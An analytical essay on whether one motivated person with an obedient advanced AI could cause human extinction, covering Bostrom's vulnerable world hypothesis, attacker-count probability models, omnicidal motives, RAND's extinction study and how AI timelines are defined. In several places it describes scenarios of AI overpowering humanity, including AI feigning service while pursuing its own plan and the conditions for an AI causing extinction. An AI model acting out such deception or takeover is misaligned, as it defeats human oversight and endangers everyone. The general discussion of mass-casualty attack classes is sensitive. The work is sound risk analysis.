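# How Quickly One Person With Advanced AI Could Cause Human Extinction, and How AI Timelines Should Be Defined

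## What the question asks and what its answer depends on

Some of the scientists who built modern artificial intelligence think it could cause human extinction, meaning the death of every human being. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed a 2023 statement on the danger published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. One way it could happen is that a person who wants everyone dead gets help from a sufficiently capable AI. The AI would not have to rebel against humans.

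*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, by who, if anyone, intends it. The first category is for scenarios nobody intends, such as an economy that machines increasingly run for machines, until farmland goes to other uses and people starve. The other four are for intentional killing by a state, an institution such as a company, an individual, or an AI. Together the five categories cover every possibility, and a scenario that fits several goes into the first one it matches, in the order listed here.

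Critch and Tsimerman use "individuals" to mean a relatively small group of people with AI assistants. In their illustrative story, several such groups rehearse attacks in detailed simulations of the world until their plans stop failing, and then carry them out. Most or all people die in the attacks and the conflicts that follow. The motives they list include revenge for genocide or environmental damage, a wish to make way for AI as humanity's successor, a wish to end suffering by ending life, and the pleasure of absolute power over others. They attach no probability to the story and do not suggest that a single person would be enough.

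A person who intends to kill one nation but kills nearly everyone still counts as an intentional killer, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. But if the attack provoked states into a war of annihilation, the first-match rule would seem to assign the case to the states. An AI that only pretended to serve its user while following its own plan would belong in the last category. The thought experiment therefore covers a fairly narrow case, in which the intent comes from a human and the AI does what its user asks.

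### Five things to settle first

The question is whether one motivated person with a highly capable AI and a short period to use it, say a year, could kill everyone, and how soon. Someone who imagines a chatbot on a laptop will say no, while someone who imagines a data centre running many brilliant AIs nonstop may say yes, even if they agree on the facts. The question can't be answered until the asker specifies what the AI can do; what money, computing power and equipment the person has; whether the rest of the world has similar AI; which event marks the end of the period being measured; and which clock is used to measure it.

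The closest published work to this question is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which argues that some future invention may let almost anyone cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines one case in which anybody can make a devastating weapon in an afternoon, and another in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make a single small one. He doubts that the second case would threaten civilization, but has no doubt that it would if the same five people could make something in a year that kills billions.

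"Highly capable" can describe AI systems of very different ability. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the researcher Richard Ngo proposes a sliding scale instead of a single threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly AI that can match people across most mental work. He rates a system by a length of time, t. A t-AGI outperforms most human experts at most mental work when each expert gets only that long. A one-second AGI would answer trivia questions, and larger values of t require much more. Superintelligence, at the far end, is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a similar standard, "obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields", but he allows a different AI to meet it in each field. Somebody with only one AI would need it to meet that standard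 in every field the project involves.

Existing AI lies somewhere between those ends, and the systems of 2023 are a poor guide to it. Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues held their written dialogue *AI Timelines* that year, when, as Cotra later recalled, AI agents were just starting to manage tasks that take a person a few minutes. A later commenter on the dialogue, citing the evaluator METR from memory, put AI's time horizon at 40 minutes, meaning that AI succeeded half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. The commenter added that this horizon had doubled roughly every 200 days for several years. Kokotajlo commented a few years after the dialogue that AI had roughly reached a stage he had sketched in it, at which many millions of people treat an AI as a coworker and it writes a good deal of code. Senior figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed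 a statement that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduces in his newsletter.

How much the person can get out of an AI depends partly on how many copies of it they can run. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI no smarter than a human could still defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in total population and resources. He has in mind AI systems acting for themselves, but the same arithmetic applies to a person who owns them. In the comments on *AI Timelines*, readers' guesses about the cost of running an early human-level AI ranged from about $200 an hour down to about $15. At the higher price, a million dollars buys 5,000 hours of work, or two and a half years of one full-time employee. At the lower price, it buys about 33 years. These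 are rough figures from 2023, and real prices may be very different, but they show that price could change the amount of work a person can buy by a factor of ten, even if the AI's intelligence stays the same.

The answer also depends on equipment, because somebody or something has to act in the physical world, and machines for that purpose spread slowly. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* points to the driverless-taxi company Waymo, which has working software but still needs years to build up its fleet. The speaker also guesses that humanoid robots would need 10 to 20 years to go from a first good prototype to a hundred million or a billion cheap, repairable machines. A lone attacker would need far fewer robots, but if the plan depends on machinery that does not yet exist in quantity, a better AI alone does not supply it.

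### An AI nobody else has, and an AI everybody has

The third item on the list, whether others have similar AI, splits the question into two that sound alike. In the first, someone in today's world gets an AI from the future, and nobody else has anything close to it. In the second, the same AI is developed in the ordinary way, and hospitals, police forces, software companies and governments have it too.

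Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes these cases in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky describes a rapid doom caused by a single failure to control a very powerful AI. Christiano accepts that this would happen if somebody were "magically given an extraordinarily powerful AI" and failed to align it, that is, to give it goals its makers would endorse. But he thinks such a scenario is very unlikely in the real world. He argues that by the time any AI can decisively overpower humanity, other AI systems will already have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research and development.

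Christiano was writing about AI that slips out of human control, but the same distinction applies when the AI's owner is murderous. The first version of the puzzle tests how much damage the AI could do to a world that never prepared for it. The second is a forecast about a society, so it depends on assumptions about what everyone else has done with their AI in the meantime. A person can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second.

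In the second version, the number of attackers grows along with the number of defenders. Bostrom considers a case where an average individual can make a bomb that destroys a city. One person might still be unable to devastate civilization, since building and delivering hundreds of bombs without getting caught would be very difficult. Bostrom expects devastation anyway, because hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. He calls the few people who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual", and as more people gain the means, more members of this group do too. Individuals could therefore put the world in mortal danger even if none of them could cause human extinction alone.

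Real cases would probably fall between the two versions, with some people ahead of others by months. Researchers and commentators disagree about how much such a lead matters. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, criticises a well-known scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors because the leading AI in it gains godlike economic and destructive powers while everyone else's abilities, including defensive ones, stay roughly where they were. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of the critique, grants that a rival company with a friendly AI could block any particular line of attack if it prepared carefully. But he fears that the rival still could not overcome a six-month lead, partly because the stronger AI might think of something the defenders had not. Tom Davidson, who models the pace of AI progress, disagrees in the same discussion,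 arguing that being six months behind seems fine if physical infrastructure takes years to roll out.

Davidson's point seems to hold for attacks that need a large build-out. It is weaker for attacks that need little equipment, where the outcome depends on whether the defenders used their AI for defence at all. Yudkowsky doubts that they would. In that discussion he asks why nobody had built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. This is one small example, but it shows that a world can have a defensive ability without using it.

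The exchange concerns AI companies whose own systems have acted against them. By contrast, a lone person who neither runs a leading laboratory nor has stolen from one is likely to be using AI that others also have, or weaker AI than the best available. The defenders would then have the lead.

### Where the count stops, and on which clock

The count of days or hours could end at any of at least three points: the last death, the moment people lose the ability to direct or stop what is happening, or the moment after which nobody can prevent extinction. The third would come months before the first if nobody could halt a process that still needed months to kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt, and a one-year limit excludes it here too.

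The amount of harm required is just as unsettled, and the usual terms for it differ by billions of lives. Omnicide, which is defined with the words "almost all", includes outcomes that leave survivors. Bostrom uses a much lower threshold, civilizational devastation, which is any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than 50 per cent in global GDP that lasts longer than a decade. He chose this level because he wanted to know when a danger would justify drastic remedies such as much heavier surveillance, and a disaster far short of extinction might persuade even people who hate those remedies to accept them.

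That makes sense for his purpose, but his conclusions do not apply directly to extinction. An attacker who barely meets his threshold would leave 6.8 billion people alive, and the economic half of the definition does not require anyone to die. A scientist at the research organisation RAND, writing in Scientific American, describes a team that studied the stricter question. Its three members were sceptical of the usual forecasts, which often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent, and they tried to work out how it could happen.

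An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone survives. A tyranny that nothing could ever end would qualify, even if people lived under it for centuries. Bostrom's definition covers both the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent ruin of its prospects. If every human died and AI systems carried on, humans would be extinct but intelligent life from Earth would not. Whether this was an existential catastrophe under his definition would depend on what those systems went on to do.

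The last item is whether "within a year" means working time or calendar time. Working time is the hours of labour a project takes, which is how METR and Ngo measure tasks. Calendar time is the time that passes between start and finish, which is what the Asterisk speaker has in mind when he talks about robots.

### When the AI arrives

Neither clock starts until a suitable AI exists. An AI timeline is a forecast of when that will happen, or of when AI will reach any other stated milestone. Unlike the version of the puzzle with an AI from the future, the version in which everybody has the AI requires a timeline, because the date determines what defences the world has had time to build.

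Timelines sometimes change quickly. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, reports that in 2021 forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033. Forecasters also disagree about when the same milestone will be reached. In the 2023 dialogue, the median estimates for when AI would be able to replace 99 per cent of the fully remote jobs of the time were four years from Kokotajlo, 13 from Cotra and 40 from Ege Erdil.

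A range of probabilities is better than a median alone, which doesn't show how unsure a forecaster is. Alexander gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap between AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that meets his bar for superhuman ability will last less than a year, a 50 per cent chance that it will last less than four, and a 75 per cent chance that it will last less than ten. He also thinks it more likely than not that superhuman AI will arrive before human-range AI has finished spreading through the economy. If he is right, many of the people who might defend themselves with AI will not yet be using even human-range AI when superhuman AI arrives, so the world at that point will not closely resemble either version of the puzzle.

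In a forecast of AI progress, the choice of milestone matters as much as the date. The dialogue's moderator warned that automating remote jobs was a very imperfect stand-in for AI risk. In the comments on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo separated that milestone from "overpower ability", his term for the point at which AI could defeat humanity. He guessed that AI would first become able to do nearly all remote work, then to overpower humanity, then to do nearly all work of every kind, perhaps all within the same year, though replacing the workers would take longer. He reasoned that overpowering humanity would probably require an AI that can do original research, but not the sophisticated robots needed for manual jobs. He was thinking of a coalition of AI systems with their own aims. Neither of the two questions the forecasters answered was about when one person with an obedient AI could overpower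 humanity.

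## The case that one person could do it quickly

Bostrom argues that individuals could bring down civilization, and he begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need material that is very hard to produce, and that difficulty, along with treaties, has kept the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. In a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a few common objects.

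In Bostrom's version of history, Szilard has no good way to keep the secret. He can't persuade other physicists to stay quiet without telling them why. If the US government banned nuclear research, the students it shut out would speculate about the reason, and eventually one would guess right. Governments also couldn't confiscate objects that are in every house. In the outcome Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, people flee the others, and the state keeps order with informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic one, law breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

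Physicists could only find out which of these worlds they lived in by doing the physics. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present state, which he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't watch people closely enough to stop every crime that nearly everyone abhors, and countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. Human motives also vary so much that a few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would act to destroy civilization even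 at great harm to themselves. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the few people willing to destroy civilization, even at great cost to themselves, make devastation extremely likely. A technology can be harder to use and still qualify if each attack does more harm. If five semi-skilled people could kill billions with a year's work, Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. He also imagines a blogger explaining how anyone could use a laboratory's latest result for mass destruction, which might leave governments only hours or days to respond.

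With AI added, the argument has six steps:

1. There is, or will be, some method of killing on a vast scale that a few people could carry out if they knew how.
2. AI will give ordinary people the know-how, so the number who could use the method will grow from a few specialists to millions.
3. Among millions of people, some will want to use it, whatever it costs them.
4. Police and governments can't reliably stop every one of them in time.
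5. One success is enough to devastate civilization, or a few hundred smaller ones by people who have never met.
6. Devastation will therefore probably follow soon after the method becomes widely usable, unless governments first become much better at prevention.

### Whether such a method exists

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023), by the physicist Michael Nielsen, describes "recipes for ruin", which are simple, easily executed methods that are almost impossible to govern and could end humanity or at least do world-changing damage. Nielsen leaves open whether any exist on Earth, but he thinks people would be bad at telling in advance. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet where fire is almost unknown, but where the sand would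 burn across the whole surface if anyone learned enough chemistry to light it. The inhabitants would find the danger absurd until shortly before they could cause it.

Nielsen argues that ruin could be easy to cause deliberately even though it hasn't happened by accident. Random processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years, whereas somebody who understands the subject can search where the danger is. New weapons generally come from that kind of directed search. Nielsen prefers to treat the hypothesis separately from AI, but his argument suggests that an AI capable of original science could add to the danger by searching faster than people do. A person whose AI can only explain existing knowledge would need a recipe that somebody had already found.

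This makes undiscovered recipes easier to believe in, but it is weak evidence that any exist. Leahy, an expert, was wrong about the atomic bomb, but the bomb was extremely hard to build. Nielsen notes that it took a project costing more than $20 billion in today's money. Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable. He implicitly believed this for most of his life and now has doubts.

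### How AI would spread the means

Concern that individuals could cause mass destruction predates modern AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that twentieth-century weapons had mostly stayed in the hands of states because they needed rare materials, protected information or large-scale facilities. He thought that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would need only knowledge, and that their products could copy themselves. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Because companies were developing these technologies for profit, he did not expect the secrecy that had surrounded military work.

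Joy thought a breakthrough leading to machines that build products molecule by molecule was quite likely within 20 years, but none had come by 2020. His distinction between materials and knowledge has been more useful than this forecast, because it helps identify what would have to change before individuals became dangerous.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed this worry as a joke based on Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips over decades. *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes his Moore's Law of Mad Science, which is that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If the minimum were 160 today, and scores followed the usual bell curve, about 260,000 people would be clever enough. After 48 years the minimum would be 128, and about a thousand times as many people would qualify. Nobody should take these numbers seriously, but AI worries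 people who found the joke plausible because someone who can rent intelligence from an AI doesn't have to wait 48 years for the minimum to fall.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest version of that worry in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates the essay to 26 January 2026 and recommends it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei quotes Joy at length and agrees with him about the danger from individuals, though he finds him too pessimistic overall.

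Amodei argues that the ability to kill on a vast scale and the wish to do it rarely occur in the same person. Somebody with the ability has probably trained for years, and has a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these. There are exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Joy, whose friend was badly injured by one of Kaczynski's bombs, said it was lucky Kaczynski had not studied biology instead.

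Amodei thinks AI would break the link between ability and restraint, because "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He is less worried about AI reciting facts than about it guiding an average person through a complicated project for weeks or months, fixing problems as they arise, as technical support does for a customer. A malicious loner would then have a specialist's ability without the specialist's reasons for restraint. Amodei thinks there may be many such people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it.

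If Amodei is right, AI would give the means to more people, and those people would be more dangerous on average than the specialists who have the means today, because the specialists are less inclined to mass murder than the average person.

### How long the wait would be

If N people have the means, each makes an attempt in any given year with probability q, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, there will be an average of Nq attempts and Nqp successes a year. The chance of a year without a success is (1 − qp)^N, which is close to e^(−Nqp) when qp is small. If the attackers act independently and the three numbers stay the same, the expected wait for the first success is about 1/(Nqp) years.

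The figures below are invented.

| Situation | N | q | p | Attempts per year | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only specialists have the means | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 years |
| A thousand times as many people have them | 10 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 years |
| The larger group is also ten times as willing | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 year |
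| The larger group is no more willing, and success is far less likely | 10 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 years |

A thousandfold rise in N shortens the wait from longer than recorded history to a decade, but a thousandfold fall in p cancels that effect, as the last row shows. The number of people with access to a technology can be roughly estimated. There is no record for estimating the chance that an attempt kills everyone, because nobody has come close to doing so.

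A low p also gives the world time to react. If each attempt had a 1 in 100 chance of success, there would be 99 failures on average before the first success. Governments would respond to those failures by restricting access or improving their defences, which would lengthen the expected wait. The argument is strongest when p is close to one, because the first attempt could then succeed before governments had any failures to react to.

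The formula can also mislead because a p of 1 in 100 can mean two different things. Each attempt might have an independent 1 per cent chance of success, or there might be a 99 per cent chance that the method can't work at all and a 1 per cent chance that it works every time. With ten attempts a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a decade is about 63 per cent in the first case and about 1 per cent in the second. Someone who doubts that any method could kill everyone has the second kind of uncertainty, so multiplying the number of attackers barely changes their estimate.

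*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) presents a similar model. John Sotos, a physician, wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. In his model, E is the number of people, groups or states able to end a civilization, and P is the yearly probability that each of them does so. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), the median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years, and the mean is less than 1/(EP) years.

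His E and P correspond to N and q. He has no separate p because he assumes that an attack never fails once triggered. E accounts for some of the difficulty instead, since it counts only people who could both make a weapon and deliver enough of it, and it falls as defences improve. He sets E at about 2 for the present world, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia.

Sotos then asks what would happen if biotechnology gave many more people the same power. As a rough guide to how many might acquire it, he counts the people who published scientific papers on genetic techniques, and finds that at most 180,000 had published five or more in eight years. If E rose to only 10,000 and P were one in ten million, there would be a 1 per cent chance of collapse within ten years. If E were a million and P one in a billion, the median survival time would be 700 years. If E also grew by 1 per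 cent a year, a median of 600 years would fall to about 190.

Sotos admits that a defence might end the danger, but gives reasons to doubt that it would do so for long. There could be a series of different attacks, each needing its own defence, so that a new vulnerability opens as the last one closes. Besides inventing a defence, people would have to detect the attack, produce the remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, and distribute it before the harm spreads too far, and governments would have to make the right decisions quickly. Amodei likewise expects defenders against biological attacks to be at a disadvantage, although he thinks better technology could change that.

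Sotos comes very close to the case of a single motivated person when he considers someone who acquires the means specifically to use them. That person's P is 1, and the model's expected survival time drops to zero, but only because Sotos assumes certain success and leaves out the time needed to prepare and carry out an attack. For a person who is already determined and already has the AI, N and q are both 1, so only p and the length of the project still matter.

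"Quickly" therefore has two meanings in this debate. Bostrom's few years and the waits in the table are times until somebody succeeds, not how long any one person would need. Amodei's weeks or months of guidance refer to the work of one attacker, but the attack he has in mind would kill millions rather than everyone.

### Who has wanted to kill everyone

For a long time, writers on these risks paid far more attention to weapons than to the people who might use them. The philosopher Émile Torres complained about this in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The article compares a world where nearly every citizen can get many kinds of world-destroying weapon with one where a quarter of the population can get a single kind. The second is clearly safer if one looks only at the technology, but the first could be safer depending on who the citizens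 are, because a low enough q in the formula makes up for a large N.

Bostrom argues for a q above zero mostly on statistical grounds. People differ so much that for almost any terrible act, some small fraction would choose it, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion or curiosity. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, agree that among 8 billion people at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, but nobody has counted them. Sotos tries out values of P rather than deriving them from evidence about people, so these models' inputs remain guesses.

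Kallenborn and Ackerman also examine real groups and the beliefs that might motivate them. Some, like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, believe that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin. Aum Shinrikyo tried to start an apocalyptic war, and its 1995 attack in Tokyo killed 13 people and injured thousands. Others think that nature can flourish only without humans, or at least without civilization. One example is the Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto describes humankind as an alien species to be removed from the planet. A third belief, strong negative utilitarianism, holds that reducing suffering matters above all else, which could make ending all life seem kind. Philosophers have discussed that implication since 1958, but Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted it.

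Many of the people in this record wanted some humans to survive. Aum's leader expected to emerge from the war as a new Christ. A radical environmental group called RISE planned to replace humanity with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. Kaczynski would have been content to destroy industrial civilization. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself to press a button that killed millions of people. The wish to kill everyone seems much rarer than the wish to kill a great many, so a model of extinction should use a lower q than a model of devastation. q should still be above zero, because a few people do want extinction and an attacker could kill more people than intended.

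Kallenborn and Ackerman find some reassurance in the fact that existential harm is currently much easier for a group to cause than for one person, because the members of a group usually have to share a motive. People won't join because of someone else's private delusion, so the plan needs an ideology that others can accept, and few ideologies call for everyone's death. This is a good reason to think that the threat has been small so far, but it would be a much weaker reason if an AI could do the work of accomplices, because the AI would not need to share the delusion. The attacker would also have nobody to argue with and fewer people who might go to the police.

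The objection Amodei takes most seriously is also about motive. Many violent people are disturbed and act unpredictably, and they may lack the patience for months of work even with an AI directing every step. Biological attacks could infect the attacker, don't suit the military fantasies common among such people, and are hard to aim at a chosen enemy. Killers also copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, though no change in technology explains the shift.

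Amodei considers this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and ideological terrorists have shown plenty of patience. Among people who want to kill as many as possible, only one has to succeed. He would still bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he worries about the total risk from millions of people over a few years.

The tendency to copy could raise the risk as well as lower it. Bostrom notes that after one attack, everybody would know that such attacks were an option. In that case q would not stay constant, and the attackers would not be independent of one another, although the formula requires them to be. Years could pass without an attempt, and then several could come close together.

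Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict the idea that able people rarely want to kill. Amodei answers that if attacks are difficult, the people who succeed will be the able ones, even if ability makes a person less likely to try. He predicts that if attacks became easy, less able people would begin to carry them out, as they already do with crimes that require little skill, such as school shootings. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the same facts would also fit a world in which ability and motive were unrelated.

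Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, gives historical examples of dangerous agents but also asks who would have been most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened, a question from Luke Kemp's work on "Agents of Doom". Torres recommends combining the two approaches. A list of people who want the world to end could easily leave out those with the most power to end it. Amodei is likely more worried about powerful actors than lone ones, but only where the danger is that somebody seizes power. He thinks that when destroying is much easier than defending, weak actors can do enormous damage, and they far outnumber powerful ones.

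### Whether individuals are becoming more dangerous

If technology is steadily giving individuals more power to kill, data should show it. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) responds to Bostrom's paper and to people in the technology industry who say that small groups can do more and more damage with weapons, computer hacking and other means. He says he has yet to see a data series that shows this for any of the harms they mention.

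Hanson's post also cites Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. It also cites Anders Sandberg, who looked for signs of the trend in the history of weapons. Sandberg found that the lethality of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

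A reader correctly replied that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build, but that would affect the trend only if theft were becoming easier. A better reply is that Bostrom's argument doesn't require a trend. A black ball could come out of the urn after centuries of harmless draws, and no graph of earlier attacks would have predicted it. Nuclear weapons destroyed two cities 12 years after they were first conceived. Kelly and Sandberg were also writing before anyone could rent an AI that works on its own, so we can't learn much from their observations about what happens when individuals can.

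Still, Hanson's point weakens the case that individuals will soon be able to devastate the world, because without a trend, that case rests on an argument about what could be invented and on predictions about AI. The need for support teams is a particular difficulty, since an AI might replace the specialists in a large team, but someone would still have to do the physical work.

Hanson also worries about making policy from extreme cases. Bostrom thinks general protection against black balls would take far more effective policing and global government, and he says little in the paper about their drawbacks because he considers them well known. Hanson warns that it may be very hard to weigh extreme but unlikely scenarios that call for more government against those that call for less. Someone could accept this objection to Bostrom's remedy and still think the danger is real.

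### From devastation to extinction

Even if every step of the argument holds, it leads only to the devastation of civilization, which most people could survive. Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which is still more than double the combined share killed by the world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918. He defines a separate hypothesis for existential catastrophe, the x-VWH, but doesn't argue for it in the paper.

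Others who hold this view are no more specific about how everyone would die. Nielsen's definition of a recipe for ruin covers both human extinction and lesser damage. Joy cites two estimates of the risk of extinction, at least 30 per cent from the philosopher John Leslie and somewhat under 50 per cent from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but neither is an estimate of what one person could do. Amodei mostly writes about deaths in the millions. He mentions one speculative biological danger that could, in the worst case, end all life, but stresses that scientists are very unsure whether anyone could create it and what it would do. He also stresses that AI would have to be far more capable than the systems of early 2026 to help someone create it.

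For the argument to apply to extinction, p must be the chance that an attempt kills everybody, which is the chance that it causes devastation multiplied by the chance that the devastation leaves no survivors. If the second factor were 1 in 1,000, the ten-year wait in the table would become 10,000 years again. The RAND team studied the harder requirement, that nobody survives, when it asked how AI could cause extinction.

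The second factor could be very small, because devastation tends to remove the attackers too. In Bostrom's pessimistic version of "easy nukes", the fighting may end only when society is too reduced for anyone to build a bomb, but some people are still alive at that point.

A 2013 model by Cooper, which Sotos describes and builds on, shows how far apart in time a population collapse and extinction could be. Cooper imagined 10 billion people, growing by 2 per cent a year, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing something that kills half the population on average. On those figures, the first attack would come after about nine hours, and the population would fall to around 10 million within a year or so. Attacks would then become rare because few people would be left to carry them out, and the population would have time to recover between them. Extinction, which Cooper defined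 as fewer than 4,000 people remaining, took 8,000 years on average.

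## The case that killing everyone is too hard for one person

Sceptics about extinction expect real attacks to undermine themselves, much as they do in Cooper's model. An attacker who wrecks society also loses the power stations, factories and helpers they relied on, and the survivors are scattered, hard to find and on their guard.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, examines whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked on the study with an engineer and a mathematician. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it, which would have taken only one good counterexample.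 Because they asked only whether an AI could succeed, and not whether it would try, their work is fairly easy to apply to a murderous person, whose willingness to try is already assumed.

### What RAND found

The team looked at nuclear war, pandemics and changes to the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads.

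Other researchers mostly agree about nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the academic literature, cites one team of modellers who think a war between the United States and Russia could kill over 5 billion people and another who expect milder effects on the climate. He thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the world much less able to cope with anything else. A commission of the medical journal The Lancet is more pessimistic. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), the commission examined 17 threats and found that only nuclear war and the malicious use of AI had "extinction potential" this century, with a low likelihood for both. "Extinction potential" is a weaker condition than RAND's "conclusively", so the commission and RAND may disagree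 less than they seem to.

Vermeer's RAND article calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. RAND's study is more guarded, judging by the passages in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The team could not determine whether extinction was likely but "cannot rule out the possibility". The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they knew what was happening, and someone or something would still have to reach them.

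The team judged that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But deliberate heating on a much greater scale could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live, so they called it "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They were unsure what AI would contribute, however, and the project would require a large industry to go unnoticed by international monitors.

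The study supports the hypothesis less than its sceptical reputation suggests, because it found one possible counterexample and left one case undecided. The results are more reassuring about a lone attacker, since the scenario that came closest to refuting the hypothesis needs heavy industry, which a person with an AI and a year to use it doesn't usually have.

Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to aim for extinction, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without humans to maintain it.

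A person with an obedient AI supplies the intent to kill everyone, which matters because RAND found that none of its scenarios could cause extinction by accident. The person can also do physical work, has a legal identity and may have some money, but none of this gives them control of large physical systems or keeps machines running after the technicians are dead. RAND considered human attackers as well as rogue AI. In its pandemic scenario, as the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) points out, humans oversee and carry out the attack. The study found it plausible that various human actors could one day mount such an attack, but killing everyone would be much harder than mounting one.

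### From most people to all people

A disaster that killed 99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave 80 million, more than live in France. At 99.99 per cent, 800,000 would be left. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and an attacker would have to kill 99.9999 per cent to leave only 8,000. Each extra nine means killing fewer people than the one before, but they are harder to reach, because whatever has kept them alive (distance, isolation, luck, immunity, caution) tends to go on protecting them.

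No global catastrophe in human history has been that severe. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, yet people survived across both continents. He adds that an extinction-level catastrophe would have to both kill virtually everyone in every environment people live in, leaving any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce, and unfold faster than people could understand the threat and respond.

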